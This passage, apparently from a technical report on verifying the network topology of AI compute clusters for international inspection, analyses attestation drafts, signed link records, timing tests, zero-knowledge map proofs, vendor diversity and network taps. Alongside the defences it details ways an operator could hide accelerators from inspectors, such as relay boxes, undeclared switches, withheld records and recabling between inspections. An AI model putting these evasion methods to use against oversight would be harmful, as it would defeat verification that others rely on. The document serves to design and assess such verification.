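Spine 1 can present its own passport to leaf 3 in the same way. Steps 3 and 4 repeat whenever the link reauthenticates, even if Verifier A hasn't made a new appraisal.

A link that fails the check can still carry ordinary traffic. An operator could therefore connect the hidden leaf 5 without a passport and train a model across it, as long as they didn't mark the training traffic as sensitive. Most AI fabrics also use BGP rather than IS-IS, so an operator would have to adapt the last step.

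The comparison in step 5 has a possible gap. Spine 1 accepts leaf 3 if the registers haven't changed since the appraisal. But under another rule, it accepts leaf 3 even if they have changed, as long as leaf 3 hasn't restarted and the appraisal is recent. An operator could then run altered software for a short time. An earlier check in the same list appears to require matching registers, so the second rule may be a mistake.

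### What the measurements leave out

Verifier A must be able to assess three things: whether the hardware is genuine, whether it recognizes the individual device, and whether the device has loaded only approved software. It can also assess the device's settings. None of these assessments covers cables:

| What the operator does | Does leaf 3's passport change? |
|---|---|
| Loads altered startup software on leaf 3 | Yes |
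| Replaces leaf 3 with another genuine switch | Yes, because the identity differs |
| Turns off LLDP on one of leaf 3's ports | Only if Verifier A checks the settings |
| Moves a cable from spine 1 to spine 2 | No |
| Plugs more servers into leaf 3's unused ports | No |
| Attaches leaf 5 to both spines | No |

The passport also has no field for the port or the neighbor, so leaf 3 would present the same appraisal on every link, and only the fresh quote would differ. The draft doesn't tie the quote to the link's MACsec key either. Unless the authentication method does, a box between the switches could pass spine 1's nonce to leaf 3, return the genuine passport, and then agree on its own keys with spine 1.

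Attesting the device still makes its neighbor records more credible, much as the software signature check does on Cisco's ACI switches. How much it helps depends on when the software is measured. One passing grade in the software assessment requires approved software only during startup, while another requires it afterward as well. An operator who replaced a SONiC switch's LLDP container while the switch was running could still get the first grade, so an inspector should insist on the second.

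Products may measure less than that. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the switch tray in its GB200 systems, which connects GPUs over NVLink rather than Ethernet. Security chips sign measurements of the tray's firmware, and a TPM covers the programs that start the operating system and some of the startup settings. NVIDIA provides a certificate for each signing key, so an outsider could check that the keys are genuine. However, the measurements include nothing about links.

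### Devices that can sit unseen on a link

Birkholz and colleagues allow the trusted topology to contain "transparently-transited" devices, which forward packets whose contents they can't read. A switch in the middle of an encrypted link is one example. These devices need neither a TPM nor a passport. This is reasonable for a customer who wants secrecy, but an inspector could mistake several cables and the switches between them for a single link. The draft also suggests running an encrypted tunnel through untrusted devices so that they count as transparent.

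MACsec protects one "hop" at a time, but Seaman explains that a hop can similarly contain several switches that the two ends don't see. The extent of the hop depends on the address the two ends use for their key-agreement messages. According to Juniper, the default is 01-80-C2-00-00-03. A standards-compliant relay with two ports may forward frames sent to this address, but not frames sent to LLDP's usual address. Juniper lets administrators use the LLDP address for key agreement, and an inspector should ask for this setting, although it wouldn't stop a box built to forward everything.

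MACsec does limit such a box. Without the link's key, the box can forward frames but can't add valid ones of its own, so the operator couldn't use it to connect 8 hidden accelerators through that link. For MACsec to stop the operator, the switches would have to negotiate their keys and store them where an administrator can't read them.

### An unfinished draft and its relatives

The second section of the July 2025 version of Trusted Path Routing was still a placeholder, titled "My Section" and containing only the word "foo". The draft lacked the passport's final data format, and its open questions included how to handle sensitive traffic when no trusted path exists. Birkholz and colleagues published it as an individual draft that no working group had adopted, and it expired on January 8, 2026.

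*Extending Trusted Path Routed* (Krontiris, Giannetsos and Birkholz, 2025) argues that the design can't detect or respond to a device compromised after admission. That seems too strong, since each reauthentication brings a new quote. But a quote shows only what is in the registers, so an attack that leaves them unchanged would go unnoticed.

A broader effort, Network Attestation for Secured Forwarding (NASR), aimed to give customers proof about the whole path of their traffic. In *NASR*, Cam-Winget and Iannone (2025) requested a meeting to form a working group. The main example was a Swiss bank whose data must stay in the country, although the shortest route from Sion to Geneva runs through France. According to the minutes of the March meeting (IETF, 2025), participants agreed by 84 to 11 that the IETF was the right place for the problem. But they voted 52 to 47 that it wasn't tractable,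 and 57 to 34 against the proposed charter. The effort ended in May without a working group.

The minutes also record that NASR could provide evidence that traffic passed through a particular device, but couldn't prove that it didn't pass through others. This limit applies to any topology witness.

Trusted Path Routing doesn't appear to have a direct successor. In April 2026, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* listed active work on subscribing to a device's attestation evidence, which would help with step 1, but no draft on routing through attested devices. *SRv6 Path Verification* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal updated in June, addresses attacks that divert packets from their intended route. It applies to networks in which packets can carry a list of waypoints, and it concerns the route packets take, not which cables exist.

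### Moving the verifier outside

In Trusted Path Routing, the neighboring switch receives the passport and decides what to do with it. The version by Birkholz, Voit and colleagues (2024) assumes this switch trusts Verifier A and already has the keys to check its signature. An operator who administers the switch can choose the verifier, install its keys and decide which findings are acceptable. An outside inspector would need to take over several of these choices.

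The inspector would first need copies of the passports. An outsider can check these, unlike a MACsec tag, because they contain public-key signatures. But spine 1 chose the nonce, so the inspector can't tell from the nonce whether the passport is recent. The inspector could send its own nonce to leaf 3 over the management network, which would produce fresh evidence about leaf 3 but none about its cables. To connect that evidence to the cables, spine 1 would have to sign a record of which passport arrived at which port.

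The inspector would also need to know whose key signed the quote. The draft uses an LDevID key, which the operator's administrators can create. The inspector should require proof that this key belongs to the same device as the manufacturer-issued IDevID. Otherwise the operator could enroll a TPM from an ordinary computer and present it as a switch.

Verifier A would have to work for the inspector, or at least not for the operator. *Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (NASR) Architecture* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows switch makers to run verifiers outside the operator's network, and in one variant the verifier sends its result directly to the customer. But the operator's software still chooses the devices on the path and collects their evidence, so it could leave some out.

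The inspector would then have to set the policy, including which software versions are acceptable. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a software fingerprint means little unless somebody has audited the software it identifies. It suggests publishing the software with a log that nobody can secretly rewrite, so that an operator can't use a malicious version and later hide having done so.

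Operators have a good reason to resist giving an outsider control over links. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one false attestation result can mark equipment worth millions as unfit for use, and that a large AI cluster needs almost every component working. An inspectorate could instead receive the attestation results without the power to shut down a link, and investigate failures in person.

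## What a link record signed at both ends would prove

Trusted Path Routing gives an inspector signed evidence about each switch, but not about which ports a cable joins. The missing parts exist elsewhere. RIFT's messages include the neighbor and its port, an outsider can check L3DL's signatures, and a manufacturer's certificate ties a key to a physical device. None of the products or standards described so far combines all of these. The record below does, but only to illustrate what the combination could establish.

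### An illustrative record

The record covers the link from port 9 of leaf 1 to port 1 of spine 1 (the values are made up):

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First device | leaf 1, serial number L-0001 | Its maker's device certificate |
| First port | port 9 | Leaf 1's port hardware |
| Second device | spine 1, serial number S-0001 | Its maker's device certificate |
| Second port | port 1 | Spine 1's port hardware |
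| Random value | 7c41…e90a | The verifier, which picks a new one for each round |
| Time | December 5, 2026, 10:00:03 | The switches' clocks |
| Software digests | 51bd… (leaf 1), 08fa… (spine 1) | Fingerprints of the software that each switch has attested |
| First signature | 64 bytes | Leaf 1's protected key |
| Second signature | 64 bytes | Spine 1's protected key |

To produce the link record, the verifier sends a random value to leaf 1 and spine 1. Leaf 1 sends its identity, port number and the random value out of port 9, and spine 1 does the same from port 1. Each switch adds what it received to its own details, and both sign the complete record. If each switch signed only its own details, as in L3DL, neither would have signed the statement that the two are connected.

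The verifier then makes these checks in order:

1. The random value is the one it sent for this round, and the record came back before the deadline.
2. Both certificates come from makers it accepts, and neither maker has revoked them.
3. Both signatures match the keys in the certificates and cover the same content.
4. Both devices are on the operator's declared list.
5. Both software digests belong to versions that somebody has audited.
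6. Both ports exist on those models, and no other record from this round uses either of them.
7. The time in the record falls between sending the random value and receiving the answer.

If the record passes and the switches behaved as their audited software prescribes, then leaf 1 and spine 1 exchanged messages through those two ports during this round. This is close to showing that a cable joins them, but an operator has several ways to exploit the difference:

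| Deception | Example | Does the record expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | The operator replaces spine 1 with another switch | Yes, unless the operator can use spine 1's key |
| Replay | The operator submits last month's record | Yes, because the random value is wrong |
| Relay | The operator puts a box between the switches | Only if the box adds a measurable delay |
| Omission | The operator withholds the records of leaf 5 | No |
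| Collusion | Both switches sign a record of a link that doesn't exist | No |

The defense against substitution fails if the operator extracts spine 1's key. It might also fail if the key sits in a separate security chip and the operator moves that chip to another circuit board.

The defense against replay relies on the verifier's clock, not the switches' clocks, which the operator can set. The verifier's clock shows when it sent the random value and when the record arrived, so the switches must have signed in between. But the record doesn't show how the cables ran an hour later. An operator who knew the inspection times could recable before and after each one, so the verifier should inspect at unpredictable times and query all the switches at once.

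### Timing a cable

A box that forwards every frame unchanged defeats all seven checks, as relays defeated authenticated messages in the OpenFlow experiments. The box can't make signals travel faster, however, so the verifier can add a timing test. Leaf 1 sends a random number to spine 1 and measures the time until the answer arrives. The distance d between them then satisfies

d ≤ v(T − p)/2

where T is the round-trip time, p is the time spine 1 needs to answer, and v is the signal's speed, about 0.2 meters per nanosecond in fiber. Suppose T is 800 nanoseconds and p is 500. The signal spent 300 nanoseconds in the fiber, so spine 1 is at most 0.2 × 300 / 2 = 30 meters away. An extra 200 meters of fiber would add 400 meters to the round trip, which takes 2,000 nanoseconds, or 2 microseconds.

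Making a digital signature usually takes far longer than that, and the time varies. In *Formal Analysis of Secure Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks*, Poturalski, Papadimitratos and Hubaux keep the signing out of the measurement. In one of their protocols, the first device sends a random number, and the second replies with a random number of its own after a fixed delay. The second device signs both numbers only after that exchange. In the example, spine 1's port hardware would send the quick reply and its security chip would sign later.

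The result also depends on p being right. If the verifier assumes 500 nanoseconds and a modified spine answers in 100, the operator gains 400 nanoseconds, enough to hide 40 meters of fiber. The verifier should therefore set p to the shortest time in which the hardware could answer.

The test's usefulness depends mostly on where the switch takes its timestamps. Published measurements of discovery messages handled in software are far too coarse. In the TopoGuard+ experiment, the delay on genuine links sometimes rose by 7 milliseconds. Many network chips can instead record the time as a frame passes through the port, commonly to within tens of nanoseconds.

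| Error in the round-trip time | Error in the distance |
|---|---|
| 7 milliseconds (the spread in the TopoGuard+ test) | 700 kilometers |
| 2 microseconds | 200 meters |
| 20 nanoseconds (good hardware timestamps) | 2 meters |

With hardware timestamps, the verifier could easily detect that a supposed neighbor was in another building, but a box in the next rack would be much harder to detect.

### What the theory of neighbor discovery rules out

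Better clocks don't fully solve this problem. *Secure Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks* (Poturalski, Papadimitratos and Hubaux, 2008) examines whether exchanging messages and measuring time can ever establish that two devices communicate directly. In the radio networks it studies, a wall may separate two nearby devices and an attacker may pass messages around it. Cryptography can establish who created a message, but not who transmitted it.

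Their model gives each device a "local view" of the messages it has sent and received, with their exact times. A protocol is any rule that decides from this view whether the other device is a neighbor. The rule must never declare two honest devices to be neighbors when they are not. For every distance up to a chosen range R, it must also recognize a genuine neighbor in at least one situation.

No rule can meet both requirements if the attacker's relay adds a delay of R/v or less. The proof compares two situations that look the same to the devices. In the example fabric, they could be these:

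- **A direct link.** A 30-meter cable joins leaf 1 and spine 1. A signal takes 150 nanoseconds each way.
- **A relay.** The switches are close enough for a 20-meter route. The operator runs 10 meters of cable from each switch to a box that takes 50 nanoseconds to forward a signal. The total is 50 + 50 + 50 = 150 nanoseconds each way.

Each switch receives the same messages at the same times in both cases, so a protocol that accepts the direct link can also accept the relay. Signatures don't help, because the box passes them on unchanged, and neither do perfect clocks, because there is no timing difference to measure.

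If the longest cable in a hall is 100 meters, R/v is 500 nanoseconds. When the clocks at both ends are synchronized, a single message is enough to measure the delay, and timing alone can rule out a relay that adds more than 500 nanoseconds. A challenge and response needs no synchronized clocks, but Poturalski and colleagues found that it is secure only against relays that add at least twice that delay, here 1 microsecond. This is presumably because an attacker can relay just one of the two messages and use the whole time allowance on it. Many data-center switches forward a frame in less than a microsecond, so the operator might not need special equipment to relay messages undetected.

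Poturalski and colleagues cite one relay for radio signals that took 15 to 20 microseconds, which a timing test would catch, and another, used against car keys, that took about 20 nanoseconds. An optical switch, which redirects light without converting it to an electrical signal, adds little beyond the delay of its own fiber.

The researchers also found that two devices can get around the impossibility if both have trustworthy information about their locations, because they can compare the signal's travel time with the distance between them. Any extra delay exposes the relay, however small R/v makes it look. An inspector could try something similar by measuring the installed cable and checking that the travel time matches its length. In the relay example, a signal should take 100 nanoseconds to travel through 20 meters of cable, so a time of 150 nanoseconds would be suspicious.

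The proof for this second method assumes that signals travel in a straight line and that the attacker has no faster channel. Fiber doesn't meet the second condition, because signals travel at about 0.2 meters per nanosecond in fiber and about 0.3 by radio. Over 30 meters, a radio link takes 100 nanoseconds and fiber takes 150, which leaves the operator 50 nanoseconds for the relay's electronics. For the same reason, the verifier has to use 0.3 for v to get a strict distance bound, which raises a 30-meter bound to 45 meters.

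Measurement errors let the operator hide a longer relay delay. Poturalski and colleagues calculate that an attack can succeed if the relay's delay is below 2(δ + τ), where δ is the timing error and τ is the location error, expressed as travel time. With a timing error of 10 nanoseconds and a cable-length error of 1 meter (5 nanoseconds in fiber), the limit is 30 nanoseconds, so the 20-nanosecond relay would pass.

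A better approach might be to prevent the relay from being used to attach more accelerators. MACsec can do this if administrators can't read the link's key and the MACsec settings reject unencrypted traffic. The two switches could include a fingerprint of that key in the signed record. The record wouldn't show whether one cable or two ran between the switches, but the hidden accelerators couldn't use the link.

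### When the switches themselves are dishonest

All these results assume that the devices at both ends are honest. In an AI cluster, the same operator administers both, so this assumption depends on the protected keys and the audited software. If the operator can make both keys sign any record, the second signature adds no evidence, and the operator can invent links between switches in different cities.

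Controlling only one key is less useful, because an honest switch signs a record only after receiving matching messages on the right port. But the operator can still make a distant switch appear close. Suppose spine 1 is dishonest and is in another building. A box next to leaf 1 answers the timing challenge and sends both random numbers to spine 1, which signs them afterward. Leaf 1 measures a short distance to the box and receives a valid signature from the spine. To prevent this, the protected hardware that controls the key would also have to answer the challenge.

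Poturalski and colleagues leave out dishonest devices because a model of whole messages doesn't capture how such devices can gain time by guessing individual bits of an answer.

If devices have no cryptography and only compare reports, the number of faulty devices a network can tolerate depends on its connectivity, which is the smallest number of devices whose removal splits the network. In *Discovering Network Topology in the Presence of Byzantine Faults*, Nesterenko and Tixeuil prove that guaranteed detection of a fault requires connectivity greater than the number of faulty devices. For every device to discover the true topology despite the faults, connectivity must be more than twice that number.

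Removing both spines from the example's six switches disconnects the leaves from each other, so the network's connectivity is 2. The switches could detect one liar among them, but couldn't be sure of finding the true map despite it. If the map includes the NICs, each of which has only one link, connectivity falls to 1 and the switches can't be sure of detecting even one liar. SAKURAONE's 16 leaves and 8 spines have a connectivity of 8, enough to detect seven liars or to find the true map despite three. Signatures improve on these limits by preventing one switch from forging another's report. But an operator who controls the software on every switch could make all of them lie.

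### Accounting for every port

Signing link records does not stop the operator from withholding some of them. To address this, each declared switch could also sign a list of all its ports. Each entry would give the port's link record or state that the port is empty, switched off, or active without an identified neighbor. The verifier would compare the number of entries with the number of ports on that switch model, allowing for splitter cables, which turn one fast port into several slower ones.

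Suppose each leaf in the example has 12 ports and each spine has 6:

| Switch | Ports to NICs | Ports to switches | Empty ports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each leaf | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Each spine | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| All six switches | 32 | 16 | 12 | 60 |

The 16 ports to other switches must match in pairs, which gives 8 links, and each of the 32 ports to NICs must match a declared NIC. Suppose the operator connects the hidden leaf 5 to both spines. If the spines' software reports accurately, each spine lists five active ports instead of four. Turning off LLDP on leaf 5 no longer hides it, because the spine still has to list the port as active. Leaving the entry out doesn't work either, because the account would then have five entries for a switch with six ports.

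The accounts can support a strong conclusion if the NICs sign them too. If every port of every declared device is either empty or leads to another declared device, no undeclared device has a cable to any of those ports. This would also expose a second plane, because each NIC would have to report its port on that plane. Relays remain an exception, as do other connections out of a server, such as its storage network, unless the declared scope includes those connections.

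The accounts can't reveal a switch or NIC that has no cable to a declared device. If the operator connects leaf 5 and its 8 NICs only to each other, all 60 entries stay the same and remain true. Each device reports on its own ports, and the undeclared leaf 5 doesn't report at all. The verifier can't notice that a signature is missing if it doesn't know the device exists. Evidence of such equipment has to come from elsewhere, such as the switch maker's sales records, the building's electricity use or a physical search.

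### Proving a property of a hidden map

An operator might accept signed records but refuse to hand over a complete map of its cluster. Thomas Groß, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, developed a method for this situation. An auditor inspects the infrastructure and signs a graph of it, with points for devices and lines for connections. The owner can then use a zero-knowledge proof to convince others that the signed graph has a certain property without revealing anything else about it.

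In *GSL*, Sfyrakis and Groß (2020) describe how the method represents the graph in numbers, giving every device and every label its own prime. If leaf 1 is 101 and the label "Switzerland" is 7, the signed entry for a leaf 1 in Switzerland contains 101 × 7 = 707. To show that a hidden entry has this label, the owner proves that the number is divisible by 7 without disclosing the number. To show that the label is absent, the owner proves that the number and 7 have no common factor. Their software includes labels for countries, so that a cloud company can prove where its machines are. The mathematics can't show that leaf 1 is really in Switzerland, so the proof is only as reliable as the auditor's work.

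According to Newcastle University, the software's developers wrote it in PRISMACLOUD, an EU research project that used graph signatures for an auditing service and a tool for certifying topologies. In Sfyrakis and Groß's tests on a desktop computer, larger graphs took longer to sign.

More recent work comes from quantum key distribution (QKD), which shares encryption keys over optical links. Its range is limited, so the keys pass through intermediate stations, and customers want to know that a suitable route exists. *Topology-Hiding Connectivity-Assurance for QKD Inter-Networking* (Cozzolino, Krenn and Lorünser, 2026) shows how two network owners can jointly prove that a route runs through both their networks. The first owner commits to the device where the networks meet, which fixes the choice without disclosing it to the customer. Each owner then proves that a route connects its own customer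 to that device. Two companies with adjoining AI clusters could use the same idea to prove that their machines form one cluster.

In that design, the proofs grow with the whole network. Colombo, Cozzolino and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hidden Paths*, avoid this by having the auditor sign every device and link separately. Each signature also covers a random tag that is the same for the whole map, so the owner can't combine a link from one map with a device from another. For two NICs on different leaves of the example fabric, a proof would work like this:

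1. The verifier gives the identifiers of both NICs, any conditions on the devices and links, and a maximum of five devices on the route.
2. The operator privately picks a route: the first NIC, its leaf, a spine, the other leaf and the second NIC.
3. It proves that it holds the auditor's signatures on all five devices and the four links between them, that the links join up, and that everything meets the conditions.
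4. The verifier checks the proof with the auditor's public key. It doesn't learn which leaves or spine the route uses.

If both NICs are on the same leaf, the real route has only three devices. The operator repeats the last NIC twice, using loops that the auditor signed for this purpose, so the verifier can't distinguish the route from one with five devices. With ten attributes per device and per link, half of them disclosed, a proof for five devices is about 8 kilobytes. For a route of 64 devices with eight attributes each, Colombo and colleagues measured 353 milliseconds to create the proof and 275 to check it.

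They also sketch a proof that two devices are not connected. The auditor gives every device a number identifying the separate network it belongs to, and the owner proves that the two devices' numbers differ. In the earlier case of two halls with 60,000 H100s each, the operator could prove that the halls were separate without disclosing either map.

Like plain link records, however, signed ones can prove separation only if the set is complete. The auditor would therefore need the port accounts, or an equally thorough check, before assigning the numbers.

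Removing devices or links from the map is another difficulty. The auditor can add them without signing the rest again, but removing a device or link requires a new version of the map and a way to make verifiers reject proofs from the old one. Otherwise the operator could keep using signatures on cables it has unplugged. In a cluster where cables fail regularly, the auditor would have to decide which removals justify a new version. The method also has no efficient quantum-resistant variant yet.

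Someone still has to see the whole map to sign it. A national agency might do this and let foreign inspectors see only the proofs. For simple questions, such as how many accelerators a cluster contains, the agency could just sign the number.

### Signatures for 100,000 NICs

For a rough estimate, assume a two-tier fabric of 512-port switches, in which each leaf uses up to 256 ports for NICs and 256 for spines. A cluster with 100,000 NICs then needs 391 leaves and 256 spines. It has 100,000 server links and 391 × 256 = 100,096 switch links, about 200,000 in all. The other rows assume equal capacity in every tier, and a record takes about 300 bytes without certificates:

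| Design | Link records | Signatures | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tiers, one plane | 200,000 | 400,000 | 60 megabytes |
| Three tiers, one plane | 300,000 | 600,000 | 90 megabytes |
| Two tiers, four planes | 800,000 | 1.6 million | 240 megabytes |

At 10,000 signatures per second, a modest rate for one processor core, checking even 1.6 million would take less than three minutes. Storing signatures for zero-knowledge proofs would take about 48 megabytes for the two-tier cluster with one plane, by Colombo and colleagues' formula of 160 bytes per device and link.

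Signing could take longer because security chips are slow. At ten signatures per second, a spine with 391 links needs 39 seconds and a leaf with 512 needs 51. The verifier's deadline would have to allow for this, which would give somebody time to move a cable from one port to another.

It would be faster for each device to sign once for all its ports. Its port account would contain the details of every link, and the verifier would match the accounts from the two ends. Every link would still have a signature from both sides, but the two-tier cluster with one plane would need 100,647 signatures, one for each NIC and switch, instead of 400,000. With four planes, the number would rise to 102,588, because the extra planes add switches but no NICs.

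## Whether several vendors make independent witnesses

Two signatures on a link record look more convincing if they come from different companies' devices. Suppose that Arista made the leaves in the example fabric, Cisco the spines and NVIDIA the NICs. Every link then joins devices from two makers, and the case for trusting the map goes like this:

1. Different companies made the devices at the two ends of each link.
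2. Each company certifies its devices with its own keys.
3. Each company's devices run different code.
4. A false link therefore gets onto the map only if two companies' devices fail at the same time, which is unlikely.

The last step also requires that no single person, part or event can make both devices fail, an assumption the list leaves out.

### Many makers in the market, often one in the cluster

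The market has several large suppliers. According to IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026), NVIDIA took 21.5% of revenue from data-center Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026 and Arista took 20.7%. IDC's figures for Cisco work out to about 18%. The other 40% includes switches from Huawei and HPE, and probably many that contract manufacturers build for cloud companies.

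These shares cover all data centers, and the AI part is growing quickly. Sales of Ethernet equipment for AI backends more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026). The ranking is also less certain than it looks, because IDC (2025) had already put NVIDIA at 25.9% and Arista at 18.9% for the second quarter of 2025. Those figures are hard to reconcile with IDC's later statement that NVIDIA first took the lead in 2026.

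A single cluster is usually less varied than the market. SAKURAONE has only Edgecore switches, Cisco's reference design has only Cisco switches, and a Spectrum-X cluster commonly combines NVIDIA's GPUs, NICs and switches. If the example fabric were a Spectrum-X cluster, NVIDIA would have made the devices at all 80 link ends. IDC credits NVIDIA's rise to this combination of products and reports that the combination is winning deals that switch-only vendors can't match. IDC also expects stronger competition from Cisco, Arista and companies that build on Broadcom's chips. No public data seem to exist on how many AI clusters use switches from more than one maker.

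If an owner buys the leaves from one vendor and the spines from another, every switch link joins devices from different vendors. But an owner with two planes might find it simpler to buy each plane from a different vendor. Each of the 16 switch links in the two-plane example would then join two devices from the same vendor.

### Parts that several makers share

Switch vendors often don't make the chips in their switches. Liang (2026), in *Nvidia GPU-network ecosystem tops data center Ethernet switches*, describes Broadcom as a chip supplier deeply involved in this market. Arista builds most of its switches around Broadcom's chips, and Edgecore's switches for SAKURAONE and Meta's for its scheduled fabric use them too. IDC's ranking of switch makers doesn't show who supplies the chips, and comparable 2026 market shares for switch chips don't appear to be public.

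Competitors also use each other's chips. In 2025 Cisco announced the N9100, a switch with NVIDIA's Spectrum chip that can run either Cisco's operating system or SONiC. Dell's PowerSwitch SN6000 uses NVIDIA's newer Spectrum-6. A link between a Cisco spine and an NVIDIA leaf could therefore have NVIDIA chips at both ends. *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric* (Cooney, 2026) reports partnerships between Arista and companies including AMD, Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft, which may lead to more sharing.

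For neighbor records, shared software is probably a bigger problem than shared chips. The chip reports which port a message arrived on, but software writes the record. Switches of different brands can run SONiC, which uses the LLDP program lldpd. Many Linux servers also use lldpd, so a single bug could cause the same error at both ends of a server link.

The premise about keys is the strongest. A thief who steals Cisco's signing key can't use it to certify a fake Arista switch. But several makers may use the same supplier for the security chips that hold their devices' keys. In 2017 researchers found that some of Infineon's security chips generated weak RSA keys, and the flaw affected computers from several brands. A shared open design such as Caliptra would get more scrutiny than a private one, but a flaw that everyone missed would affect every maker that used the design.

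### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose two witnesses each confirm a false link 10% of the time (an illustrative figure). If their errors are independent, both will confirm it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each witness's failures come from a shared cause, such as a bug in lldpd. The shared cause occurs with probability c = 0.05 and makes both fail. The rest of the time, each fails on its own with probability q. The total for each witness is still 10%, so

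c + (1 − c)q = 0.10

which gives q ≈ 0.053. The chance that both fail is

c + (1 − c)q² ≈ 0.053

or about 5.3%, more than five times the figure for independent witnesses. A third witness of the same kind hardly helps:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two witnesses both fail | Three witnesses all fail | Two witnesses disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 18% |
| A tenth | 1.8% | 1.1% | 16.4% |
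| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The last column could mislead an inspector, because witnesses that share more causes disagree less often and so seem more reliable. Two switches that always agree may both be accurate or may have the same bug.

The calculation also assumes that failures are accidental. An operator who wants to cheat looks for a way to make both witnesses fail, and can use it on every link that matters.

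### Maker, software, administrator and jurisdiction

Whether a mixture of vendors helps depends on the threat. For the fabric with Arista leaves, Cisco spines and NVIDIA NICs, the position is roughly this:

| Threat | Independence needed | Does the mixed fabric have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the LLDP software | Software | Yes, unless the devices share a program such as lldpd |
| A thief steals one maker's signing key | Maker | Yes |
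| The operator extracts keys from the devices | Maker, including the supplier of the security chip | Perhaps |
| The operator turns off LLDP or withholds records | Administrator | No |
| A government orders its companies to certify fake devices | Jurisdiction | No |

Using switches from several vendors helps guard against forgery, because the operator may have to defeat two different security chips to invent a link between an Arista leaf and a Cisco spine. But to hide leaf 5, the operator only has to change settings and leave out records, and it has the administrator password for every device, whoever made it. Administration is the most important of the four for an inspector who doubts the operator, and adding vendors doesn't improve it.

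Jurisdiction matters most under a treaty. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya assumes that in the worst case the cheater is "a colluding pact of a government and all its domestic companies". NVIDIA, Arista, Cisco and Broadcom are all headquartered in California. A Chinese inspector who made this assumption about an American cluster would have to count all four as one witness. An American inspector might trust their switches in a Chinese cluster, but the Chinese operator would worry that the switches were being used to spy.

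Cankaya would therefore have at least three separate computers check the evidence, one trusted by the operator's side, one by the inspector's side, and one by a third party. The computers must come from different supply chains and share little code, and no result leaves the room unless they agree. This seems more practical than asking an operator to build its fabric with switches from three countries, because the checking equipment might fill only three racks.

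Baker and colleagues look for independence in different kinds of evidence. They propose six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in AI chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A whistleblower and a network tap share few points of failure, but some other pairs share more. Whistleblower programs and interviews both depend on the loyalty of the same staff, and taps and power meters both fail if the operator can secretly bypass them.

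### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable to equipment that the verifier controls. On optical fiber, a passive splitter can do this by diverting 5% or 10% of the light. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes taps that compute a fingerprint of the data, sign it and send only the fingerprint to the verifier. The operator keeps the data and must produce it if the verifier asks. The operator can also put its own splitter on the tap's output to check that the tap isn't leaking secrets.

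The cost depends on where the taps go:

| Location | What the taps capture | Estimated share of data center cost |
|---|---|---|
| The cables that leave the building | All traffic with the outside world | About 0.01% or less |
| The storage network | Fingerprints of the models and data that the cluster loads | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| The optical links of the backend | Random samples of the traffic between accelerators | 0.2% to 1.5% |

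For xAI's Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion, the backend range is $19 million to $140 million. The estimates cover materials but not the guards and cameras that would stop the operator from bypassing the taps.

The backend carries far too much traffic to record in full. Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every link between groups of 256 GPUs and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to the recording equipment. This captures about 0.01% of the traffic, but the operator can't predict which part.

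Taps could also expose hidden machines. Suppose the verifier taps the 8 switch links in the example, and the 8 accelerators on leaf 5 train a model together with the declared 32. Their packets have to cross a tapped link to reach leaves 1 to 4, so the tap would record unfamiliar addresses even if the spines' software had been altered to ignore leaf 5. The operator could disguise the addresses or encrypt the traffic, but this takes more work than turning off LLDP.

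Taps on the links between switches miss all traffic between NICs on the same leaf, which make up 112 of the 496 possible pairs of declared NICs, or 23%. Covering those pairs requires taps on the server links too, which raises the number of taps from 8 to 40. If the 8 hidden accelerators work only with one another, their traffic crosses none of the 40 tapped links.

The verifier wants taps as a check on the operator's map, but needs a reliable map to know where to put them. Cankaya writes that the verifier must make sure every path it cares about has at least one tap. Random sampling doesn't help with a missing path, because it only chooses among links that already have taps. The problem is smaller at the edge of the building, where the verifier can ignore the wiring inside and look for cables that cross the walls. But taps there reveal little about how the machines inside connect.

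Several optical questions are also open. Fast links have little light to spare, and Cankaya expects that even a loss of half a decibel, about what a 10% splitter causes, would measurably increase failures across a large fleet. A 5% splitter takes less light from the link but leaves less for the tap. At the highest speeds, the tap would probably need an amplifier. Passive taps are mostly impractical on multimode fiber, a cheaper type that many clusters use for short links, so some owners would have to replace transceivers. Supply could also be a bottleneck. At one optical switch for every 256 GPUs, a world stock equivalent to 15 million H100s would need about 58,600 switches, and manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023.

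Copper cables are even harder to tap, because a passive splitter can't divide an electrical signal. NVIDIA's NVL72 system connects 72 GPUs in a rack with copper, and Cankaya thinks the planned NVL576 could train a model as large as today's frontier models inside one rack. The maker of the switch chips or the signal-boosting chips would have to add an output for the tap, so the verifier would again depend on a vendor.

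Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider replacing the NIC with one that monitors the accelerator's traffic and that a third party might be able to build. In the example, 32 such NICs would put a device that the operator didn't choose at one end of every server link. Petrie and Aarne caution that retrofitted hardware may be easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator than built-in hardware, and so may need a tamper-resistant enclosure.

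### Limiting bandwidth from outside

A verifier could also limit how much data a group of machines can send outside the group. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very little external bandwidth. They could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but they couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. According to the report, this would probably require physical access and only minor changes to existing technology, and the verifier would not have to see any of the operator's code.

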